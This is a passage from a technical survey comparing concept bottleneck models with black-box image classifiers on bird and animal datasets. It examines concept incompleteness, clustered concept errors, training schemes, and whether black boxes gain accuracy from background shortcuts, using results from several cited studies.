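A concept model can legitimately exceed 37.5%, because the data-processing inequality limits its prediction by the information in its own scores, which come from the image, rather than by the information in a worker's record of that image. Saralajew and colleagues call the figure the centre of a "reference band" and explicitly reject treating it as a ceiling.

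A model's scores can legitimately contain more than that record. A yes-or-no label records only whether a belly is yellow, while a score can also reflect how yellow it is. If the worker made a mistake, a well-trained network may still get the attribute right. The classifiers also had only about two dozen training birds per species to learn how noisy labels relate to species, and more examples might have raised the figure.

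Given this figure, however, it is hard to argue that the recorded attributes account for the usual accuracy of concept models on CUB. The models would have to read the bird's attributes so much better than the workers did that accuracy doubled. Some of the extra accuracy may legitimately come from better reading of the attributes, but some may not. Saralajew and colleagues used probes and occlusion tests to look for its source.

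The choice of labels also changes the accuracy of complete models. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM and a CEM on each kind of label, with the same attributes and the same backbone:

| Model | Class-level labels | Per-image labels | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 72.6% | 58.2% | 14.4 |
| CEM | 76.9% | 67.5% | 9.4 |

The table does not include a black box, so it does not give the accuracy gap itself. But a black box never uses concept labels, so its accuracy would be the same in both columns. Switching to per-image labels must therefore widen the CBM's gap by 14.4 points and the CEM's by 9.4, whatever a black box with this backbone would score. Per-image labels are noisier and less informative about the species, and the comparison does not separate these two effects.

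### What happens when researchers remove concepts

Deliberately removing concepts is a more direct way to study incompleteness. If a CBM's accuracy depends on the information in its concepts, removing most of them should lower its accuracy and leave the black box unaffected.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly kept 25% of the CUB attributes and 10% of the AwA2 attributes, then retrained a black box and a joint CBM. De Santis and colleagues ran a similar test on frozen image features. For AwA2, they kept nine of the 85 attributes: black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary. The table gives label accuracy in both studies, with gaps in percentage points calculated before rounding.

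| Study and dataset | Concepts | Black box | CBM | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, CUB | All 112 | 71.2% | 71.0% | 0.2 |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, CUB | Random 25% | 71.4% | 56.5% | 15.0 |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, AwA2 | All 85 | 89.2% | 87.5% | 1.7 |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, AwA2 | Random 10% | 89.3% | 76.3% | 13.1 |
| De Santis and colleagues, CUB | All 112 | 81.7% | 68.6% | 13.1 |
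| De Santis and colleagues, CUB | Subset | 81.3% | 54.6% | 26.7 |
| De Santis and colleagues, AwA2 | All 85 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 0.0 |
| De Santis and colleagues, AwA2 | Nine | 97.6% | 74.2% | 23.4 |

In every case the black box stayed within half a point of its earlier accuracy, while the CBM lost between 11 and 23 points. The photographs, the backbone and the shortcuts available to the black box all stayed the same, so an incomplete set of concepts can produce a large accuracy gap on its own.

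De Santis and colleagues' AwA2 result is especially clear because they also varied the class predictor. With the nine attributes, a linear predictor reached 74.2% accuracy, a small neural network 74.5%, logical rules 74.1% and algebraic formulas 74.4%. If the linear predictor had been too simple, the neural network should have done noticeably better. Four such different predictors reached nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the concepts themselves limit it, as we would expect from the data-processing inequality.

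Concept errors can explain only a small part of that loss. If De Santis and colleagues' models predicted the nine attributes as accurately as the full 85, with about 99.5% of image-concept pairs correct, at most 4.5% of images would have an error in any of them. The rest of the 23-point loss would have to come from animals that share the same nine labels. If all 50 animals were equally common, an accuracy of 74% would correspond to about 37 distinct combinations of the nine labels.

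The CUB results are harder to interpret because the lost accuracy may reflect both missing information and less tolerance for concept errors. If two species differ in ten attributes, a model can get one wrong and still choose the right species, but if they differ in only one, a single error is enough to make it confuse them. Removing attributes can leave two species with distinct labels but fewer differences between them, so some of the loss may come from concept errors that would not have changed the prediction with the full list.

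De Santis and colleagues also tested random subsets of the CUB attributes and found that the linear CBM was more accurate with larger subsets, as both explanations predict.

Removing attributes lowered the CEM's accuracy less than the plain CBM's. In De Santis and colleagues' tests, the CEM fell only from 97.6% to 97.4% on AwA2 and from 81.8% to 77.7% on CUB. Its concept vectors can carry information about the image that the remaining attributes do not describe, so that information was still available after the removal, unlike in the plain CBM.

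### How much of the gap incompleteness can explain

With class-level labels, incompleteness in the strict sense explains none of the accuracy gap on CUB. The 112 labels together identify the species, so a CBM that predicted them all perfectly would outperform every black box measured so far. Incompleteness probably explains little or none of the gap on AwA2, because a CBM with the full attribute table matched the black box in De Santis and colleagues' experiment.

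The range of results on CUB supports this conclusion. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 0.2 points with the standard 112 attributes, while De Santis and colleagues found a gap of 13.1 points. If the attribute list itself had caused the loss, De Santis and colleagues' CBM should have come close to the highest accuracy the list allows. It reached 68.6%, but Koh and colleagues' joint model reached 80.1% with the same 112 attributes, so the difference between the two models must come from the backbone, the training or leakage.

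Incompleteness can still reduce accuracy indirectly under this scheme. The labels identify the species, but the photograph may not show the attributes that distinguish it from a close relative, and the vote may have exaggerated a slight difference between the two. A model that relies only on visible attributes will then get some labels wrong and may choose the wrong species. The loss appears as concept error, but it occurs because the attributes visible in the photograph do not determine the species.

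With per-image labels, incompleteness could explain a much larger gap. Predicting the class from the workers' labels alone gives 37.5% accuracy, about 45 points below Koh and colleagues' black box, but that gap also reflects the workers' errors and the information lost by forcing every attribute into yes or no. The joint CBM loses 14.4 points when per-image labels replace class-level ones. This is a better guide to how much incompleteness matters in practice, though an unknown part of the loss also comes from label noise.

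Nearly all published accuracy gaps on CUB, including the 2.4 to 6.8 points that Koh and colleagues found, come from models trained on class-level concept labels. Concepts missing from the list are not enough to explain those gaps. The errors that CBMs make in predicting the listed concepts are a more promising explanation.

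## How concept errors and training choices cost accuracy

A CBM can misclassify a bird even when its list of concepts is complete, because its class predictor $f$ receives only the scores from the concept predictor $g$, and some of those scores are wrong. The class predictor can offset a wrong score only with the other scores, whereas a black box that makes a mistake about a bird's breast or bill can offset it with anything else in the photograph.

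### From one wrong concept to a wrong species

Suppose two songbird species have the same labels except for breast colour, which is yellow in species A and grey in species B. CUB has a separate yes-or-no attribute for each colour, so the species differ in two labels, "yellow breast" and "grey breast". Let $f$ be the linear predictor that picks the species whose labels best match the concept list. On a correctly described photograph of A, species A matches two more labels than B. If the bird sits in shade and $g$ scores its breast as grey, both labels flip, B matches two more labels than A, and $f$ predicts the wrong species. If $g$ misses the yellow but does not score the breast as grey, the two species tie.

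More generally, suppose two species differ in $m$ labels and $g$ gets $r$ of those labels wrong. The true species' score is then $m - 2r$ higher than the other's, so $f$ scores the wrong species higher when $r$ is more than half of $m$. Errors in labels that the two species share change both scores equally, so they don't affect which species scores higher.

Under this rule, scattered concept errors rarely make $f$ confuse species that differ in several labels. The CBM that Xu and colleagues trained on CUB got 3.6% of image-concept pairs wrong. If each label failed independently at that rate, $f$ would confuse two species that differ in nine labels about seven times in a million, two that differ in three labels 0.4% of the time, and two that differ in one label 3.6% of the time. Yet the CBM misclassified 24.1% of the photographs. Scattered errors could produce that rate only if a typical species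 had at least seven others within a label or two of it. A trained $f$ can be more sensitive to errors than this matching rule, since it may give a few concepts most of the weight, but scattered errors still seem like a poor explanation for so many mistakes.

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a CBM on CUB with an Inception-v3 backbone and a linear $f$. It classified 74.3% of the test photographs correctly, and 99.8% once they replaced every predicted concept with its label. Concept errors of some kind, rather than the class predictor, therefore caused nearly all of its mistakes. The experiment does not show that examining each bird more carefully would raise accuracy to 99.8%, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. Together those labels identify the species, so supplying all of them gives the model the answer.

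Small improvements in concept accuracy can raise label accuracy substantially. Park and colleagues retrained the model with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. Concept accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.2%, or about three quarters of a concept more per photograph, and label accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points to 79.0%. They did not train a black box the same way, so the improvement may not narrow the accuracy gap.

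Label accuracy depends more on which concepts are wrong than on how many are. In the original model, correcting ten randomly chosen concepts per photograph raised label accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, whereas correcting the ten with the most uncertain predictions raised it to 87.0%. On AwA2, a CBM got only 78.5% of image-concept pairs right, or about 18 wrong concepts per photograph, but still classified 86.5% of the animals correctly.

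Errors in the concept labels used for training hurt CBMs but not black boxes. When Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in CUB with a probability of 10%, species accuracy fell by 16.6 points, and at 40% it fell to 4.0%. Adding the same amount of noise to the species labels as well made little further difference. At 20% noise, concept accuracy fell to 66% on the most vulnerable concepts, about 23% of the total, but stayed at 99% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the class score were all among the vulnerable ones.

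These experiments probably overstate the harm from the flaws in CUB's own labels. Random flips give photographs of the same species conflicting labels. The voted labels are consistent within a species, so a network can learn them even where they don't match the bird in the picture.

### Concept errors come in clusters

The accuracies Xu and colleagues report provide a simple test of whether concept errors are scattered. If a CBM gets each of $k$ concepts right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability $p^k$. This is $0.964^{112} \approx 0.016$ for CUB and $0.979^{85} \approx 0.16$ for AwA2. The table compares these predictions with the measured overall concept accuracy. Its other figures are calculated from the same accuracies.

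| Plain CBM of Xu and colleagues | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concepts per photograph, on average | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Photographs with every concept right, if errors were independent | 1.6% | 16% |
| Photographs with every concept right, as measured | 36.4% | 80.3% |
| Wrong concepts per photograph that has at least one | 6.3 | 9.1 |

The measured share is about 22 times the prediction on CUB and five times on AwA2. The CUB figure had a standard deviation of 7 points across training runs, far too little to explain the difference. Unequal concept accuracies cannot explain it either, because for a fixed average, the product of the accuracies is largest when they are all equal. A mix of easy and hard concepts would therefore lower the prediction below 1.6%.

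Concept errors cluster by image. Most AwA2 photographs have none, and the rest average nine. If errors were independent, photographs with at least one error would average about two. The clustering would be expected if the network sometimes mistakes one species for another. A network that mistook a wolf for a fox would get every label on which the two animals differ wrong, but it would get every label right on photographs where it recognised the species. Saralajew and colleagues note that class-level labels reward a network for recognising the species and assigning that species' labels.

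The pattern is suggestive, but other causes would produce it too. Many features are hard to identify when a bird is blurred or half-hidden. Misjudging one colour usually produces two wrong labels, and a bird's wing and back often share a colour, so an error about one may come with an error about the other. On CUB, a model that describes a female bird perfectly can still be marked wrong on several concepts if her plumage differs from the majority description.

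Confusing whole species cannot be the full explanation on CUB. The CBM got at least one concept wrong in 63.6% of the photographs but misclassified only 24.1%, so in at least 39.5% of them it made a concept error and still named the right species. If the network had swapped one species' entire concept list for another's, $f$ would normally have named the other species. A direct test would be to count how many of the faulty lists exactly match the list of one of the other 199 species.

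Clustering also helps explain why the energy-based model of Xu and colleagues, without its direct branch from image to class, classified fewer birds correctly than the plain CBM, even though it got every concept right for 68.0% of the photographs. Its concept accuracy was 96.8%, hardly better than the CBM's 96.4%. It made almost as many concept errors as the CBM but in half as many photographs, with about 11 errors in each faulty list. If $f$ is right whenever the whole list is right, the model misclassified about 86% of the photographs with any concept error, compared with 38% for the plain CBM. The model chooses concepts and class together so that they fit each other, which probably turns partly wrong lists into complete descriptions of the wrong bird.

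Black boxes confuse species too, and Xu and colleagues' black box misclassified 17.4% of the birds. When a CBM's concept errors come from mistaking one species for another, the black box may make the same mistakes on the same photographs, and these would not contribute to the gap. The gap depends on the photographs that only the CBM gets wrong, which cannot be identified from the published accuracies. Some of these errors probably come from how the CBM learns its concepts.

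### Why joint training does better

Sequential and independent training fit $g$ without the species labels. The loss penalises an error in breast colour equally whether or not it would change the predicted species, so training does not prioritise the concepts that separate close relatives, whereas the black box is trained only to tell species apart.

Joint training gives $g$ some of that signal. Suppose the true species is A and the model divides all its probability between A and one rival, B. With the usual cross-entropy loss and a linear $f$, the class loss changes with the score of concept $j$ at the rate

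$$\frac{\partial L_Y}{\partial \hat{c}_j} = p_B\,(w_{Bj} - w_{Aj})$$

Here $p_B$ is the probability the model gives to B, and $w_{Aj}$ and $w_{Bj}$ are the weights of concept $j$ in the two species' scores. If the weights are equal, the rate is zero and the class loss doesn't change the concept's score. If the concept favours A, training raises its score, and the higher $p_B$ is, the faster it rises. The class loss therefore corrects the concepts that help distinguish A from B.

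The CUB results fit this account. Koh and colleagues found that joint training had a lower species error rate than sequential training (19.9% versus 24.3%), but only a slightly lower concept error rate (3.1% versus 3.4%). The difference in concept errors is about a third of a concept per photograph, so the errors that joint training removed were probably ones that had affected the species prediction.

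But a model can reduce the class loss by basing its "yellow breast" score on any feature that separates A from B, not just a yellow breast. Only the concept loss pushes the score to match the named concept. In one of Saralajew and colleagues' models, which scores each concept from a small patch of the image, adding the class loss raised species accuracy based on these scores from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. Some of joint training's accuracy gain on CUB may therefore come from species information that the concept names do not describe.

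Another disadvantage of independent training is that $f$ learns from true concept labels but receives predicted ones at test time. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends sequential training as a compromise, because it removes this mismatch and still trains $g$ without the class loss. On CUB, however, the mismatch does not seem to hurt accuracy, since the independent and sequential models had nearly the same error. Leakage can also still occur with sequential training. In a small synthetic example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a sequential model reached 95.9% label accuracy, although a classifier given the true concepts reached only 74.5%.

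The mismatch is clearer on the knee x-rays. Koh and colleagues found that the independent model was slightly worse than the other two when using predicted concepts, but the best of the three when they replaced all ten concepts with their true values, because its $f$ had been trained on true values.

### The concept weight and the form of the scores

Koh and colleagues found some trade-off between class and concept accuracy in joint training on CUB, with lower class error when the concept weight $\lambda$ was small enough. They found little trade-off on the x-rays, but a $\lambda$ of 0.01 made interventions slightly harmful.

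They used the same weight of 0.01 per concept for the bird dataset, CUB, where it is less extreme because there are more concepts. The losses for CUB's 112 concepts have a combined weight of 1.12, against 1 for the class loss, while those for the other task's ten concepts have a combined weight of only 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two tasks also use different loss functions, but it suggests why the concepts kept their meaning better on CUB.

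Accuracy can also depend on whether $f$ receives raw scores (logits) or probabilities. The logistic function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns a logit $\ell$ into a probability. When Koh and colleagues passed probabilities to $f$ in the joint bird model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. Their black box's error was 17.5%, so this change doubled the accuracy gap, from 2.4 points to 4.9.

Koh and colleagues suspect that the logistic function makes training harder. Its slope is $\sigma(\ell)(1-\sigma(\ell))$, which is at most 0.25 and falls to about 0.007 at a logit of 5. Once $g$ predicts a concept with high confidence, rightly or wrongly, very little of the gradient from the class loss reaches it.

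Alternatively, probabilities may carry less usable information than logits. Logits of 4 and 8 are far apart, but they correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, which a linear $f$ can barely distinguish. If the network uses the strength of a "yellow breast" score to separate two yellow-breasted species, converting the score to a probability largely removes that signal. The error rates are consistent with both explanations. Interventions worked better with probabilities, where a person can enter 0 or 1, so the more accurate design, which uses logits, is again harder to correct.

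### When a bottleneck should help

Koh and colleagues derived a bound for linear regression that shows where a bottleneck can instead be an advantage.

As before, there are $d$ measurements and $k$ concepts, with noise variance $\sigma_C^2$ for the concepts and $\sigma_Y^2$ for the target. Koh and colleagues also fix the scale of the weights so that concept noise passes to the target at full strength. When $p$ is much smaller than $n$, fitting $p$ weights to $n$ training examples by least squares adds an error of roughly the noise variance times $p/n$.

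The black box fits $d$ weights directly to the target, which contains both kinds of noise. The independent CBM meets them separately, with the concept noise entering through the $d$ measurements and the target noise through only $k$ concepts:

$$\text{black box: } (\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2)\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{CBM: at most } \sigma_C^2\,\frac{d}{n} + \sigma_Y^2\,\frac{k}{n}$$

The bound, which is the CBM's excess error divided by the black box's, was 0.28 for 10 concepts, 100 measurements and a target four times as noisy as the concepts. It rises to 0.55 with equal noise and to 0.82 when the concepts are four times as noisy as the target. Increasing the number of concepts from 10 to 80 in the first case also reduces the CBM's advantage, raising the bound to 0.84.

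Both excess errors shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the ratio is also the share of the training data that the CBM needs to match the black box. A ratio of 0.28 means 28% of the data. This is close to the result on the knee x-rays, where the sequential CBM needed a quarter of the training set, or about 5,300 of 21,340 images. Koh and colleagues drew the smaller training sets at random and kept the training settings they had chosen using the full data.

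The bound matches the x-ray results less closely than it appears to. It describes independent training, but on the full x-ray data the independent model was the only CBM whose error was not clearly below the black box's. The concept labels may also be noisier than the knee grades, the opposite of what the bound would need to explain the benefit. Two radiologists graded each knee, and a third helped settle certain disagreements, while a single reader assessed most of the concepts. The extra labels are a simpler explanation for much of the benefit, since the multitask network, which has no bottleneck, also had a lower error than the black box.

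*VLG-CBM* (2024) drops the assumption that the concepts are sufficient and analyzes how well a linear classifier on $k$ randomly chosen directions can approximate one that uses all $d$ features. Its bound on the expected squared error is proportional to $1 - k/d$, so the bound falls linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero at $k = d$. People choose concepts for their relevance, so random directions are a pessimistic model of a real concept list.

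Later theoretical work also attributes the effect to the bottleneck itself. Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, found that a bottleneck drastically changes how three-layer linear networks generalise, whereas predicting the concepts as a side task does not.

For CUB, Koh and colleagues' formula gives little reason to expect a benefit. Class-level labels determine the species exactly, so the noise between concepts and target, $\sigma_Y^2$, is zero and the ratio is 1, whatever the number of concepts. The formula is for linear regression, so it applies to bird classification only by analogy, but it agrees with the experiment, in which the independent and sequential models were less accurate than the black box at every training-set size they tried.

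## Whether the black box wins by using background and context

Concept errors account for most of a CBM's mistakes in classifying birds, but they don't explain how a black box gets some of those same birds right. The black box may detect the bird's features more accurately, or it may use the background. People tend to photograph ducks on water and woodpeckers on tree trunks, so a network could narrow down the species from the background alone.

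### The shortcut argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In the training photographs, the class correlates with features that no listed concept describes, such as the scenery behind the bird.
2. A black box is free to use any feature that helps predict the class, including these.
3. A bottleneck filters them out, because the class predictor receives only the concept scores.
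4. The black box's lead over a CBM is therefore, at least in part, accuracy that nobody should want, because it would disappear if the scenery changed.

CUB's training and test photographs come from the same collection, so a link between scenery and species in one set probably exists in the other. A model that uses this link would then have higher label accuracy on the test set.

The claim that shortcuts produce the accuracy gap on ordinary CUB or AwA2 is an inference from results like those of Koh and colleagues. Three papers make parts of this argument, but none reaches that conclusion. Koh and colleagues write that black boxes "leverage the spurious correlation between background and label", but they are describing a dataset in which they planted that correlation. Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, agree that relying on concepts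 can protect a CBM from shortcuts, but attribute its lower accuracy to useful concepts missing from the list. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the lower accuracy to using a single interpretable model for a whole dataset.

Any extra accuracy gained from the background may also be worth having. Birdwatchers use habitat too, and a pond is fair evidence for a duck. Relying on the pond becomes a problem only if the model has to recognise ducks somewhere else, such as in a vet's surgery.

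### Using a shortcut without gaining from it

Even if a black box relies on a shortcut, its lead may come from something else. Wang and colleagues give a linear example that makes this clear. Let $C$ be a known concept, $S$ a shortcut and $U$ a legitimate feature that is missing from the concept list. The target is $Y = C + U$, and in the training data $S$ always equals $C$. Every prediction of the form

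$$\hat{Y} = (1-t)\,C + U + t\,S$$

then fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of $t$. Least squares with the smallest possible weights gives $t = 0.5$, so the black box relies on the shortcut as much as on the concept. The CBM can use only $C$.

Suppose that $C$ and $U$ are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. On data like the training data, the black box has a mean squared error of 0 and the CBM an error of 1. This lead comes entirely from $U$ and not from the shortcut, because a model with $t = 0$ would also have an error of 0. If $S$ later becomes independent of $C$ but keeps the same variance, the black box's prediction is off by $0.5\,(S - C)$ and its error rises to $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$, which is still lower than the CBM's.

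A shortcut widens the accuracy gap only if it gives the black box information about the class that the CBM's concept scores lack. This is possible on CUB. The full list of concept labels identifies the species, but the CBM's predicted scores contain errors, and the background could help the black box on photographs where those scores are wrong.

Ghosh and colleagues give a real example of a black box that relies heavily on the background but benefits little from it. They used Waterbirds, a dataset in which birds from only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, are placed on land or water backgrounds. Their black box recognised 96% of the waterbirds on water but only 67% of those on land. When they extracted logical rules from the network to explain its decisions, the rule for one misclassified waterbird included the concept "forest".

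They then fine-tuned the black box with layers that remove the influence of the background from its features. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 94.4%, compared with 63.7% for an ordinarily trained network, and its average accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 97.0%. The background therefore seems to have added only about two points to average accuracy, even though the ordinary network clearly relied on it. But a task with two classes leaves little room for improvement, so the benefit could be larger with 200 species.

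### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues tested this with all 200 species in CUB by making a dataset called TravelingBirds. They used CUB's outlines to cut each bird out of its photograph, then pasted it onto a scene from Places, a dataset of photographs of different kinds of location. For training, they gave each species its own randomly chosen kind of place. Black-billed Cuckoos, for example, always appeared on a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the pairings, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops instead.

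The table compares the errors with those on ordinary CUB. The last two columns convert the published concept error rates into the average number of wrong concepts per photograph, out of 112.

| Model | Birds misclassified, ordinary CUB | Birds misclassified, TravelingBirds | Increase in points | Wrong concepts, ordinary CUB | Wrong concepts, TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5% | 62.7% | 45.2 | – | – |
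| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 28.3 | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 24.2 | 3.8 | 8.1 |

The black box went from being the most accurate model to the least accurate, at least 13 points behind the others. That gap is far larger than the variation between seeds. The black box had also learned something besides the background, because it still classified 37.3% of the birds correctly. A model that predicted species only from the kind of place they appeared in during training would have been wrong about nearly every bird.

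The CBMs' error also roughly doubled. The independent CBM is the most informative case because Koh and colleagues trained its class predictor on true concept labels, without any images. Its extra mistakes must therefore all have come from wrong concept scores. Either its concept predictor had learned something from the backgrounds, or the concepts were harder to predict for the pasted birds. Changing the background can evidently affect the class prediction even when the model has a bottleneck.

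The increases in the table may partly reflect the pasting itself as well as reliance on the background, because pasted birds can have rough edges and the wrong lighting. Koh and colleagues do not report errors on pasted test photographs that keep the training pairings of bird and background, which would separate the effect of pasting from the effect of shuffling. The comparison between models is more reliable because all of them were tested on the same artificial photographs.

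Koh and colleagues call this a "toy experiment" and do not expect every set of concepts to make a model more robust. The experiment demonstrates that a black box will use the background when it identifies the species perfectly. But it doesn't show why the black box is more accurate on ordinary CUB, where the link between species and background is much weaker.

Background may have only a small effect on bird classification, because scenery helps most with birds that look nothing alike, such as a pelican and a sparrow, and any decent model can already tell those apart. It should help less with harder cases, such as two sparrow species that live in the same fields. But one photographer may have contributed several pictures of a species at the same garden feeder. If some of those pictures are in the training set and others are in the test set, a model could identify even a sparrow by its background.

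### Why shared concepts offer some protection

Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to species sharing concepts. Many species have a yellow breast, so the concept predictor is trained on yellow breasts against many backgrounds, and no single background is as strongly correlated with the concept as it is with a species.

A correlation coefficient shows how much this helps. In TravelingBirds, the correlation between "forest path" and "Black-billed Cuckoo" in the training photographs is 1. Now take a concept that the cuckoo shares with a fraction $q$ of the 200 species. If all species are equally common, the correlation between "forest path" and this concept is

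$$\sqrt{\frac{1/200}{1 - 1/200} \cdot \frac{1-q}{q}}$$

A typical CUB concept is present in about a tenth of the species, so its correlation with any one of those species is 0.21. The rarest concepts that Koh and colleagues kept are shared by ten species and have a correlation of 0.31. A concept unique to the cuckoo would have a correlation of 1 and no protection.

The protection is incomplete because the backgrounds together still determine every concept. Each kind of place identifies one species, and all photographs of a species have the same 112 labels. A network could therefore learn "yellow breast" as a list of the 20 or so places where yellow-breasted species appear. Looking for a yellow patch on the bird is much simpler because one visual pattern covers all of those species. So sharing concepts across species makes the background shortcut harder to learn, but the background is still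 just as informative. This fits the results, in which the CBMs made fewer mistakes than the black box but many more than usual.

### A direct branch that did not hurt

Filtering does not seem to explain the CBMs' advantage on TravelingBirds, because a concept model with a direct route from image to class kept it. Xu and colleagues' energy-based model has such a route, and on ordinary CUB that direct branch alone was as accurate as their black box. On TravelingBirds, the full model classified 58.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the joint CBM and 37.3% for the black box.

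The comparison is seriously flawed because Xu and colleagues used a ResNet101 backbone in their own experiments but copied the other models' results from Koh and colleagues, who used Inception-v3. Black boxes with these two backbones are almost equally accurate on ordinary CUB, but one may still be more accurate on unfamiliar backgrounds. The effect of the backbone remains unknown without results for a ResNet101 black box on TravelingBirds.

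If the backbone is not the explanation, the result is evidence against the idea of a filter. At prediction time, Xu and colleagues weight the direct branch 100 times as heavily as the term that links concepts to the class. The two terms may differ in scale, so the weights don't directly measure influence, but the direct branch is clearly not a minor addition. Its features come from the same backbone that is trained on the concepts, and that training may have made the features depend more on the bird.

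In that case the concept labels would provide the robustness and the bottleneck would be unnecessary. A multitask network, which is trained on the concept labels but has no bottleneck, could test this, but Koh and colleagues do not report results for one on TravelingBirds.

### Coloured backgrounds

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, tested a wider range of models on a simpler shortcut. Their own design, coop-CBM (short for cooperative CBM), adds a second output to the concept predictor. While the network learns the concepts, it also makes a preliminary guess at the class from the same features. The final class prediction still uses only the concepts, so interventions remain possible. An optional extra term, the concept orthogonal loss, makes the features of two images more alike if they share a concept value and pushes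 them toward right angles if they do not. The training loss is

$$\alpha L_C + \beta L_{Y'} + L_Y + \gamma L_{COL}$$

where $L_C$ is the concept loss, $L_{Y'}$ the loss for the preliminary guess, $L_Y$ the loss for the final prediction and $L_{COL}$ the orthogonal loss. The other letters are weights.

To create the shortcut, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou cut out the CUB birds and put them on plain coloured backgrounds. Each species had its own random colour, which appeared with 80% probability in training. The probability stayed at 80% in one test set and fell to 30% in another. The table gives label accuracy.

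| Model | Ordinary CUB | Colour matches species 80% of the time | Colour matches species 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 82.3% | 86.9% | 27.7% |
| Independent CBM | 76.0% | 81.1% | 30.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 76.3% | 81.2% | 30.8% |
| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 83.6% | 32.9% |
| CEM | 82.5% | 84.0% | 34.0% |
| Coop-CBM | 83.6% | 84.9% | 35.4% |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | 84.1% | 85.8% | 36.2% |

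When the colours became unreliable, all of the models lost about 50 points or more, but every concept model scored 3 to 9 points higher than the black box. The results in the last column vary by 2 or 3 points, so the advantage is uncertain for the independent and sequential CBMs and clearer for coop-CBM.

The first two columns are more relevant to the ordinary accuracy gap. Switching from natural to coloured backgrounds raised accuracy by 4.6 points for the black box, 5.1 for the independent CBM and 4.9 for the sequential CBM. The gap therefore narrowed slightly for both CBMs, even though the background had become a far better clue to the species. If a bottleneck kept the colours out, the CBMs should have gained less than the black box.

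The other models fit the shortcut argument better. The joint CBM gained 3.5 points, the CEM 1.5 and coop-CBM 1.3, so the black box pulled ahead of them. But these models don't have the strictest bottlenecks, where a filter should have worked best. Some of the gain may also come from removing clutter around the bird, which would help any model.

The accuracies in the last column are hard to reconcile with the description of the test. In the set with 80% matching colours, the black box got 86.9% right. Even if it classified every matching bird correctly, it must have got at least 34.5% of the others right. With 30% matching birds, the same network should score at least $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.345 \approx 54\%$, about twice the reported 27.7%. The second test set must have been harder in some other way. Perhaps its mismatched birds stood on colours that belonged to other species, while those in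 the first set did not. The ranking of the models may still hold, but the size of the drop is not a reliable measure of how much they used colour.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou ran a similar test on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The models had to tell men from women, and blonde hair served as a shortcut for "woman". When that link weakened, the black box scored 76.3%, the independent CBM 76.2% and the sequential CBM 76.1%. The joint CBM reached 80.1% and coop-CBM 81.3%. A strict bottleneck did not protect against the shortcut here, and the two models that did better had both learned the concepts and the class together.

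### Blur, fog and noise

The same study tested the models on images with seven kinds of corruption: Gaussian noise, blur, zoom blur, snow, fog, and changes in brightness and contrast. None of these removes the background or breaks its link to the class. The table gives the accuracy gap in percentage points, calculated from the average accuracy over all seven. A negative gap means the concept model was more accurate than the black box.

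| Model | CUB, ordinary | CUB, corrupted | AwA2, ordinary | AwA2, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 6.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Sequential CBM | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Joint CBM | 2.2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Coop-CBM with orthogonal loss | −1.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Corruption nearly closed the gap between the black box and the plain CBMs on CUB. Every model lost a lot of accuracy, but the black box lost more than the CBMs, falling from 82.3% to 63.3%.

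Blur is the most informative corruption because it smears fine detail but keeps a scene's broad colours and shapes. On blurred bird images, the black box scored 62.0%, the independent CBM 62.1% and the joint CBM 64.5%. This suggests that the black box's lead depends on fine detail, since some of the lead should have survived if it came mainly from recognising water, sky or foliage. That detail could be the streaks on a sparrow's breast, which a birdwatcher would accept as evidence, or pixel patterns too faint for people to see.

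This evidence is indirect. Backgrounds also contain fine detail, such as the texture of bark, and a network trained on sharp photographs may fail on blurred ones for reasons unrelated to its lead. The gaps on AwA2 were already small, so changes in them are weak evidence. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou placed backgrounds only behind birds, so their work provides no comparable evidence about the habitats of AwA2's animals.

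### When the shortcut is the quality of the photograph

Wang and colleagues looked for a model that keeps the black box's accuracy without its shortcuts. They planted a shortcut in CUB by adding visual noise to the photographs, in an amount that depended on the bird's concepts and therefore on its species, as if some species were harder to photograph well. They then tested each model on photographs with the same kind of noise and on clean ones.

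They call their own designs concept credible models. Like a CBM, each model uses known concepts, but it also has a second channel that can learn from anything else in the image. It is hard to get this channel to learn useful features missing from the known concepts without also learning shortcuts.

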